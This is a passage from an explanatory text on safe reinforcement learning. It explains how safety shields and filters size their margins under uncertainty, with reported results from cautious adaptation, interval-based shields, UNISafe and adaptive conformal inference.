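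A uniform margin also restricts the agent where the estimate is already good. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) found that adding a fixed amount to estimates that were too low made the agent perform worse, while a more targeted correction improved both safety and performance.

An early method of this kind relaxed its caution as it learned. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, compare it to a driver who takes a rental car slowly at first. The agent trains several prediction models in varied practice environments. In a new environment, it scores each plan by

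predicted reward − λ × predicted risk of catastrophe

where λ sets the degree of caution. As the agent gathers experience there, the range of outcomes it predicts narrows, and it can drop precautions it no longer needs.

The learning shields near the gravity well estimate risk as an interval instead. Suppose the data so far show only that an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it. More data narrow the interval until the two agree, but until then uncertainty lowers the reward. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, the cautious shield led to a reward of 8.27 with 4.0% of episodes unsafe, compared with 19.86 and 4.5% for a shield given the true probabilities.

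Caution about the unknown can make an agent less safe. In a test with aircraft, the agent first found a mediocre route and used it many times, which gave the shield plenty of data about that route. Other routes looked worse only because the shield had less data about them, so it kept the agent on the familiar one, though a safer route might have existed.

The size of the margin can matter far more in one direction than in the other. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, introduced UNISafe, the filter that looks for disagreement among its predictors. They set the permitted disagreement by a statistical method that uses familiar data, then tried a stricter and a looser setting on a simulated car:

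| Setting | Safe states recognised as safe | Unsafe states recognised as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 85% | 96% |
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% |
| Looser | 98% | 43% |

Compared with the calibrated setting, the looser one wrongly approved an additional 52% of the unsafe states, while the stricter one wrongly rejected an additional 8% of the safe ones. A designer who can't calibrate exactly should therefore err on the strict side here, especially if the harm is severe.

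The kind of uncertainty that widens the margin also matters. In a second test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues compared a version of UNISafe that reacted only to gaps in its knowledge with one that also reacted to ordinary randomness. The first succeeded in 72% of runs, failed in 20% and ran out of time in 8%. The second failed in 18% but ran out of time in 28%, so it succeeded in only 54%. For every failure it avoided, it left ten more tasks unfinished, which would be worthwhile only if a failure were at least ten times as bad as an unfinished task.

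Designers can also adjust the margin after deployment. The filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the prediction errors it observes to adjust the threshold at which it takes over. But all of these methods widen the margin only when the system detects its own uncertainty. Seo and colleagues warn that a prediction can be wrong even in a situation that looks familiar, and the filter may then add no margin.
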